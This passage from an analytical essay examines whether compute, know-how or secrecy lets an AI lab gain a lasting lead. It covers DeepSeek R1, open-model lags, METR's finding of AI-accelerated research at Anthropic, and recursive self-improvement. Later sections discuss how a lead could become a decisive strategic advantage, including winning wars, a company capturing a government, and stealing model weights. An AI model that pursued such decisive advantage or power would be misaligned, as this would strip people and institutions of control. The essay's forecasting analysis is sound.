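The formula's largest gap is reinforcement learning. Because it multiplies parameters by training tokens, it would give R1 nearly the same compute as the base model DeepSeek built it from, although R1 scores about 80 per cent on the 2024 AIME and the base model about 16. The equation would attribute the whole improvement to DeepSeek or to the model itself rather than to compute. Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because their data do not record the compute such models use while answering.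 When they included these models, progress at the frontier depended less on scale, though scale was still the most important factor. Their data end in March 2025, just as labs were starting to spend heavily on reinforcement learning.

The results do not depend entirely on one exam. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, compute explains about three quarters of frontier scores, and the spread between a developer's efficient and inefficient models is much wider, at 186 times. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, an analysis of 92 open models, found that adding details of design and data to size and training tokens improved predictions of a model's scores by 3 to 28 per cent. That also suggests scale matters most, with a wide range for the contribution of other factors.

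### Labs with a tenth of the compute

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI pointed out in an April 2026 essay that know-how can make up for this gap only if it helps the poorer labs more than the richer ones. If a new method halves everyone's training costs, the gap is still more than tenfold.

A shortage of chips may help a lab innovate. The lab has more reason to try risky designs that save compute, as DeepSeek did with its attention method, and less to lose if they fail than a lab with a very expensive training run. Epoch gives more weight to the advantages of rich labs, which can run more experiments and gain more from methods that work best at large scale. Large Transformer models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google.

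Copying helps the rich labs too, and Epoch takes MiniMax's and Zhipu's heavy spending on experiments as a sign that followers who copy still have to pay for research. This evidence is suggestive at best, since a follower might also run experiments because it hopes to overtake. Epoch concludes that a lab with a tenth of the compute probably cannot compete at the frontier, though it admits that its evidence is limited and that a breakthrough as large as reasoning models could change this conclusion.

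R1 looks like a counterexample. Epoch estimates that its training took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and speculatively guesses 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. DeepSeek trained V3, R1's base model, on 14.8 trillion tokens with 37 billion active parameters per token. At six operations per parameter per token, that comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ before any reinforcement learning, which is consistent with Epoch's estimate for R1. The guess for o1 assumes that OpenAI built it from GPT-4o and that the later training used comparatively little compute.

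If both figures are right, DeepSeek matched o1 with a tenth of the compute about four months later. At Amodei's rate of a fourfold fall in costs each year, four months explain a factor of only 1.6, which leaves about 6. Skill may not account for all of that, because GPT-4o was already several months old when o1 appeared, and the guess for o1 could easily be several times too high. The figures also leave out the experiments before the final training, where a follower saves the most by knowing that the result is possible.

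Half a year before R1, Liang estimated that the best Chinese labs needed four times the compute of the best foreign labs to get an equal result, which suggests that the foreign labs had a lead in know-how. He also thought that Llama's design, which most Chinese companies were copying at the time, was about two generations behind the frontier in efficiency. Yet he described the bans on shipping advanced chips to China as DeepSeek's real problem.

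Liang's fourfold figure is useful because it measures know-how separately from the number of chips. It amounts to a 12-month lag if the compute needed for a given ability falls fourfold a year. Epoch's best guess is that better methods and data now cut that compute about tenfold a year, with a plausible range of 2 to 50. At tenfold, Liang's gap is about seven months, and across the whole range it is between four months and two years. He gave no data for his estimate, and he said DeepSeek was working to close the gap.

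### How far behind open models are

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, come largely from Chinese labs with less compute than their American rivals. The gap between these models and the best closed ones is a rough measure of how far labs with less compute trail. The usual method is to count the time between a closed model first reaching a score and an open model matching it. By this method, R1 came 4.3 months after the preview of o1 (a calculation from *How far behind are open models?*).

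A May 2026 Epoch AI study, using an index that combines many tests, found that open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January. Its earlier estimate was three months. The lag is longer on some tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of 6 to 7 months in cyber skills as of October, and about 7 months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. In December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days.

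The method has two biases. The first model to reach a threshold has often had a lucky result, so if testers run more closed models than open ones, the closed models get more chances to be lucky, which exaggerates the lag. The method also looks backwards, so it can hide a growing lag. If a closed lab makes a big jump, the difference in scores widens at once, but the measured lag grows by only a day each day until an open model catches up. Late in 2026, for example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. A lag of 93 days does not predict how long an open model will need to reach 65.

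Even an accurate measure of the lag would reflect compute, know-how and release decisions together. Alibaba, for instance, keeps its best models closed. A sudden change in one of these factors would help to separate their effects. Something close to that happened in autumn 2026, when the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting chips in Asian data centres to Chinese companies, and Zhipu reportedly delayed releases because it had fewer chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, the Chinese lag could grow from between three and six months to about nine.

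If that happens, chips will look like the main reason these labs had kept up. But Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation at about the same time, so a longer lag could equally mean that the labs had lost access to its models' answers. The nine-month figure is also a trade publication's estimate of what may happen, and Raschka's later figure for Kimi does not yet show it.

### Whether the two can be separated

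Some methods are worth more to a lab with more compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared small Transformers, the design behind today's language models, with LSTMs, the older design that Transformers replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to about 1.3 × 10²² operations, the trend level for notable models in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the LSTM would need about 350 times as much.

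They treat the move to the Chinchilla scaling laws as a second change of this kind, worth a factor of 3.7 at the same scale. In logarithmic terms, the two changes account for 88 per cent of the progress they can explain. All the smaller improvements they tested, such as new ways of marking a token's position, came to less than a factor of ten at any scale. On this account, a lab with a small cluster gets much less out of the same published recipe. It may also fail to see the recipe's value, because the gain looks modest in small tests.

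Epoch thinks this effect is real but doubts its size, since the experiments used very small models and the estimate extends the trend across five orders of magnitude of compute. Gundlach and colleagues also did not test improvements in data. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Han tested these in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) by training small models on every combination of seven model designs and seven text datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

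Patel and Han caution that this doesn't prove work on model design mattered less. In their view, that work mainly made it possible to use more compute, because gradients explode, memory runs out and training becomes very slow as models grow. Their experiment, at up to 10¹⁹ operations, was far too small to run into these problems. The know-how that lets a lab train a trillion-parameter model therefore barely shows up in a test of efficiency, and in a comparison of finished models its effect looks like that of a larger compute budget.

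*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much compute it takes to discover a method, by adding up the compute in the experiments that introduced 36 pre-training methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The experiments for the original Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight GPUs, roughly a hundred-thousandth of what R1 took. Researchers could have developed about half of the 36 methods with no more than eight Nvidia H100s, or with no more operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. Barnett infers that export controls on chips are unlikely to slow the discovery of better methods in rival countries.

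Gundlach and colleagues expect limits on compute to hinder the discovery of new methods as well as their use. Barnett's numbers don't rule this out, because they omit failed experiments, later tests at full scale, and everything closed labs didn't publish. The number of operations needed to develop a new method is also growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If the trend continues, a typical new method will take about 1,000 H100s to develop by 2028, which many followers could still afford.

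Automated search may lower the cost of finding recipes. *Discovered, Not Designed* (2026) describes a system that proposes and tests changes to model training, and reports that a complete set of five searches for language-model pre-training takes thousands of GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is between a few thousand dollars and $20,000. The system tries ideas on small subsets of the data and fully trains only those that pass, which saves compute but could discard a method that helps only at scale.

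A lab can find a good recipe on a modest cluster, but it can't gain the engineering know-how to run 100,000 GPUs without having them. Nine of Barnett's 36 methods used almost no operations, because they produced the same model faster and could be tested with a few steps of training. But those tests needed a lot of hardware at once. One of the nine, ZeRO, which spreads a model's training data structures over many GPUs, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s in 2020. The Transformer's inventors had needed eight much weaker chips three years earlier.

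## Whether a decisive secret would be simple or tacit

Recipes leak, and know-how takes a long time to gather. Anyone who doubts that software alone could give a lab a decisive advantage can turn those two facts into an argument:

1. An advantage in software is either a short idea or accumulated know-how.
2. Short ideas reach rivals within months.
3. Know-how builds up gradually, so it gives no sudden jump.
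4. Therefore no software secret gives a lead that is both sudden and lasting.

Most of the cases fit, including DeepSeek's quick response to o1 and the years Meta took to master very large clusters. But the conclusion still leaves room for a decisive lead. A gradual lead can be decisive if rivals cannot keep up, and a lead of a few months can be decisive if the lab uses it to do something rivals cannot undo. The premises also have exceptions.

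### A few deep insights or many small pieces

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about what progress in AI consists of. Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights to be decisive. Human brains closely resemble chimpanzee brains, and evolution had little time to change them, yet only humans went to the Moon. He inferred that a modest change in design could produce an enormous change in ability, and that an AI able to redesign itself might make such a gain in weeks or even hours. Hanson expected progress to come from many small pieces, because he thought a capable mind needs a great many separate tools and a large store of particular knowledge. He thought these accumulate across an economy in which firms buy, copy and rediscover one another's work, and that one small team was very unlikely to outgrow everybody else.

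A deep insight would probably be short, so it could give a sudden jump. Yudkowsky did not have to worry much about leaks, because he thought the contest could be over before rivals copied anything. The many small pieces in Hanson's account would be hard to copy, but they would not give anyone a jump. The four-step argument combines the weaknesses of both, since insights leak and small pieces come slowly.

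In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any human by playing against itself, with a simpler design than its predecessor. Yudkowsky took this as support for his view, and Hanson replied that one board game is weak evidence about how many tools general ability requires. Later findings about language models are mixed. Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the progress they could explain to two changes, which favours Yudkowsky. Patel and Han found that better data saved more compute than better model designs, which favours Hanson, since a good dataset is the product of thousands of small decisions.

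### Ideas that need know-how

The best recipes, including R1's, seem to work only with a lot of know-how behind them, although the opening premise treats ideas and know-how as alternatives. Suppose a lab that can run 100,000 GPUs reliably finds a three-line change to its training code that helps only in runs of that size. It gets the gain at once. A rival that hears about the change a week later cannot use it until it can run such a cluster too, which might take a year. The lab would then improve suddenly, as with a recipe, and keep its lead for longer, as with know-how. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design grows with scale suggests that such methods exist.

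This combination would shut out most of the world, but perhaps not the owner's closest rivals. OpenAI's closest competitors already had large clusters and strong base models when o1 appeared, so several could follow within months. Such an idea stays exclusive only while no other lab has the know-how to use it, and several companies have usually reached each new scale within a year or two of the first. The first lab to reach a new scale might therefore have some months in which a short idea would be worth far more to it than to anyone else.

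A lab might instead have 20 small secrets and no great one. If each saves 5 per cent of the compute and the savings multiply, they cut the compute needed by a factor of 2.8. At Amodei's figure of a fourfold annual fall in costs, that is a lead of about nine months. No single leak would do much harm, since an engineer who left and revealed two of the secrets would shorten that lead by less than a month.

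But rivals collect small secrets as well. If a competitor had 15 equally valuable secrets of its own, it would be five behind, or about two months. Labs also find small secrets one at a time, so they accumulate as know-how does. They would add up to a large lead only if one lab found them much faster than everybody else.

### Secrets nobody hears about

The evidence that short ideas spread within months comes mostly from ideas that did spread. Suppose half of labs' valuable secrets leak within four months and the other half last four years. After two years, an outsider who studied every leaked secret would conclude that secrets last at most four months.

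Selling a product also gives rivals a hint, as OpenAI's release of o1 did. A lab that used a new technique only to speed up its own research would give rivals no evidence that it works and no answers to distil. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later founded the AI Futures Project, expected the leading companies to "go quiet" early in a period of fast progress. They would live on money from investors or governments and keep reading others' publications while keeping their own discoveries secret. He pointed out that DeepMind had survived for years without a profit.

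A mild version of this has already happened. In autumn 2026 Anthropic had three internal models better than any the public had seen, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* The public learned about them because Anthropic had invited METR, an independent group that assesses AI risks, to examine its data.

The informal poll that put insiders' advantage at about 2.5 months partly accounts for unknown secrets, because employees of AI companies know about discoveries that have not leaked. But if a lab told its staff only what they needed to know, most of the people who answered would not know its best secret.

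Secrecy is also more expensive now than it was for DeepMind. A company that hides its best model gives up the sales that would pay for its next cluster, and a company that wants to sell shares to the public has to describe its business to investors. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) quotes Anthropic's share-sale filing, in which the company states that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration of progress by AI. The method isn't in the filing, but every rival can read it and learn that acceleration on this scale is within reach. A government project would face neither pressure, so it could probably keep an internal method hidden longer than a company could.

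### How fast know-how can build up

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the best-known case for gradual progress in a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds. He argued that before anyone builds an AI that does something extraordinary, somebody will build one that does it slightly worse, because many people are trying and the weaker version is already worth money. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. If he is right, no lab will suddenly get far ahead, because its rivals will have systems only slightly weaker than its own.

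Gradual progress can still be very fast. By Christiano's definition, even a slow takeoff would be faster than any economic growth on record. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports the researcher Tom Davidson's forecast that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. He expects significantly superhuman systems within another year.

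AI systems doing research could also gather know-how faster than people do. A person learns by practice and passes the skill on to a few colleagues at a time. If a lab trained a model on the records of all its failed runs, every copy would have the lessons at once, and the lab could run thousands of copies. The lab might then gradually build up in one year the know-how that would otherwise take ten.

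Practice on real hardware limits this, because a thousand copies of a model sharing one cluster still have to take turns on it.

Some kinds of know-how also offer only limited gains. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) expect AI to produce "growth spurts" that run out. In one of their models, training's total compute is the sum of what two processes use, and AI improves only one of them. If each process uses half of the compute and AI makes one ten times as efficient, total compute falls by 45%, so training becomes only 1.8 times as efficient. Even if that process came to need no compute, training would become only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes little compute, as in making a finished model run faster, and least where a check requires a large training run, as with new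 model designs. By this account, agents would quickly learn much of what serving engineers know and then run short of easy gains, while the bottleneck elsewhere remained.

Know-how that a lab has trained into a model is also easier to steal than the habits of 200 engineers, because the model is stored as a file. A model with 1.6 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1.6 terabytes and fits on a portable drive, though the thief would still need the chips to run it.

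### A leader that speeds up

Even if recipes always leak and know-how always builds up gradually, an ordinary lead could become decisive if AI speeds up the leader's research before rivals catch up. The equation for a lead shows how. In the earlier example, where the follower's own pace is 0.8 and the copying rate is 5 per cent a month, the gap settles at four months. Now suppose AI triples the leader's pace, from 1 to 3, and changes nothing else. The gap heads for (3 − 0.8)/0.05, or 44 months of progress at the old pace, along the curve

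G(t) = 44 − 40 × e^(−0.05t)

After a year, the gap is about 22 months of progress. The leader has made 36 months of progress and the follower 18, of which 9.6 come from its own research and 8.4 from copying.

The lead in this example grows without anyone discovering a new secret, because the leader's research speeds up while the copying rate stays the same. Kokotajlo argued that copying would not speed up with research because leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, which would still work at roughly their present speed even if research went 10 or 100 times as fast.

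Kokotajlo later withdrew a key part of his argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If two identical cars join a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the gap in time stays at three seconds. If most of the leader's progress comes from public discoveries, which Kokotajlo compared to a strong wind pushing both cars, the lead in time shrinks a lot.

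The table applies his distinction to the example. In every row, the leader's pace rises from 1 to 3 and the gap starts at four months. The lead in calendar months is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now.

| Case | Gap after a year, months of progress | Lead after a year, calendar months | Gap in the long run, months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the leader speeds up | 22.0 | 7.3 | 44 |
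| Only the leader speeds up, copying rate doubles | 16.6 | 5.5 | 22 |
| Follower's pace also triples, six months later | 13.8 | 4.6 | 12 |
| Follower's pace also triples, at once | 7.6 | 2.5 | 12 |

When only the leader speeds up, the gap in progress grows more than fivefold in a year, while the lead in time nearly doubles. When both speed up at once, the lead in time first falls from four months to about a month and a half, because the follower quickly covers ground that the leader crossed at the old pace. It then slowly recovers towards four months. The strongest reply to this objection is therefore that followers could speed up promptly too, which would help them more than copying faster.

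The leader's acceleration might also end. If its pace dropped back to 1 after a year, the gap would gradually shrink towards four months, though it would still be about 14 months a year later. A shortage of chips could cause such a drop. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if a lab has enough training compute to use them. A lab whose algorithms already needed more compute than it had would then gain nothing from further ideas until it bought more hardware.

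The equation could also understate the lead, because a lab 22 months behind would probably copy more slowly, and a leader that saw its lead growing would probably guard its work more closely.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The evidence on AI-driven research changed quickly during 2026. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress. According to Cotra, the company meets it when capabilities improve twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In July, Anthropic judged in its assessment of Claude Opus 5 that the model did not cross this threshold and was not close to replacing the company's research staff.

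Cunningham and colleagues, writing in September, asked whether progress would keep accelerating if a lab added no people and no chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and find that it requires

return to research × gain in research from better AI × gain in AI from better algorithms > 1

They put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The last term comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The score rises by about 6.5 points whenever compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. The middle term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, so each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by more than about 15 per cent.

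Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is about 9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit to engineers. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive, which works out to a compounded gain of about 9 per cent for each of the 16 points. Reaching the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold gain over the same 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because it comes from the engineers' own impressions, but they also think the effect of each point is increasing. They conclude that the feedback was not yet self-sustaining but might become so before long.

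METR's report, published on 5 November, raised many observers' estimates. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal test scores and training data and interviewing the people who build the models. According to 80,000 Hours, METR found that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on tasks that are easy to measure, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The scores began to climb more steeply around October 2025. METR ruled out extra compute as the cause. It attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI, which would put the pace without AI at about 1.2 times the old one.

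With a leader's pace of 2 and the other numbers as in the example, the gap grows from four months to 13 months in a year. METR's range gives a gap of about seven to 22 months, so the threefold case is possible but at the top of that range. The copying rate and the follower's pace are still invented, and the doubling METR observed in one company may not last.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, reads its findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold. Anthropic says it is only close. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) emphasises METR's separate finding that nothing it observed would prevent further acceleration. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better successors, which then do the same. METR's finding is weaker evidence about the later stages than about the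 next year, because a bottleneck that goes unnoticed at twice the old pace could still limit progress at five times that pace.

Linch (2026) argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that the doubling understates how much AI helps. Agents speed up research work but do not by themselves supply more chips or data, and researchers find the easiest ideas first, so doubling overall progress takes far more than doubling research work. If that is right, the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported may be less exaggerated than Cunningham and colleagues supposed. The two findings are compatible either way, because a lab can double its speed with AI and still rely on new chips and staff to keep accelerating.

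There are good reasons to be cautious about the cause. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure, including most of the evidence METR found persuasive, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) points to a more general weakness, which is that existing evaluations measure parts of the feedback loop, such as how well a model does research tasks, but do not establish how much an improvement there raises the productivity of later AI development. The futurist Ramez Naam had made the sceptical case in September, before the report, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). METR's findings are evidence that something has changed, but they do not settle whether the change will reinforce itself.

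OpenAI, Anthropic's closest competitor, is probably speeding up too. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October the share of research tasks its agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 per cent for two-to-four-hour tasks, and from 13 to 35 per cent for four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI stresses that humans remain central, and success on tasks is not the same as faster progress.

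Poorer labs may be in a different position. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October. Over 250 working days that comes to $600,000, several times what DeepSeek pays an early-career researcher. OpenAI's own costs are surely lower, but a lab with a tenth of the compute could not give its staff the same help. AI-driven research may therefore widen the gap between the richest labs and the rest without giving any of the richest a large lead over the others.

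### How short a lead could be enough

Kokotajlo used military history to argue that a short lead could be decisive. He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for instance, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If progress ran 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, a 30-year lead would shrink to between three years and about four months. He put the chance that a single project could gain a decisive advantage in such a world at 30 per cent or more.

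He still stood by that part after finding his mistake, but he gave up the idea that a project could easily hold such a lead for several years while everyone accelerated. He added that it would probably be enough if one company did 30 per cent of the important research at the start.

The analogy has a weak point, because a better design has to be built into ships or aircraft before it can win a war. Kokotajlo himself mentions that the Soviet Union, despite its spies in the Manhattan Project, took four years longer than the United States to build an atomic bomb. For those four years, only the United States had the most powerful weapon in history, and it did not use it to rule the world. His claim is about what a leader could do, not what it would choose to do, but it is doubtful that the United States could have ruled the world with the few bombs it had.

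Rivals could also pool their research against a leader. Kokotajlo replied that AI progress depends on a few gifted people talking face to face, which makes it harder to share than trade, and that a successful coalition would simply be another project. The first point fits what Collins found about lasers. It fits less well with DeepSeek and Moonshot, which made good use of each other's published work without a formal alliance.

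Christiano and Kokotajlo disagree less than it seems about who could win. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* quotes Christiano as agreeing that a major world power might pull ahead technologically and "eventually be able to win a war handily", and that this would take less time as progress speeds up. He doubted that a company could do the same, but Kokotajlo thought a company might instead gain control of a government, for example through lobbying and activism.

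Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the fullest argument for treating secrets as a matter for states in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay from June 2024. He thought the algorithmic secrets labs were developing could be worth as much as a far larger cluster, and warned that the most important ones would reach China within a year or two unless labs tightened their security. He also expected automated researchers to compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, in which case a lead of a few months would equal several years of progress at the 2024 pace. This is nearly the opposite of Liang's view that any moat built on secrecy is temporary, though both could be right if a temporary lead comes at the time when it matters most.

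Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, trace the idea of an American national project to Aschenbrenner and Amodei, and consider the race it would involve unacceptably dangerous. The difficulties they list include keeping the lead and turning it into a decisive advantage over other countries. They also leave open how developers could secure their algorithmic secrets. Aschenbrenner's plan has to solve all three problems.

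Gan's model gives a rough idea of the delay that better security would cause. In it, a follower needs 12 months to catch a halted leader. Halving the rate at which knowledge spreads raises that to 14.9 months, and cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter raises it to 13.5. Gan also assumes that progress from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human experts at everything would take 18 months at full speed, with the second half of the progress coming in the last three months. A rival exactly three months behind on the same path would be halfway there when the leader finished.

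A temporary lead may not be decisive, however. In one of Gan's simulations, a follower secretly overtakes a leader that has agreed to a 36-month pause, but the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first. Once ahead, the follower no longer benefits from copying, and its own research is only about 13 per cent as fast as the leader's. Gan notes that such a breakout would be decisive only if the follower could use its lead before either side finished.

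The lead might also be in abilities that don't give a decisive advantage. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely at first to accelerate tasks with easy, automatic checks, such as programming and mathematics, than work in messier fields. They also warn that small differences in technical skill between companies could lead to large differences in power. A lab two years ahead in writing efficient training code would have an enormous commercial advantage. But to prevail over a rival state, it would also have to extend those gains to weapons, industry or persuasion, where tests are slower and other organisations hold much of the know-how.
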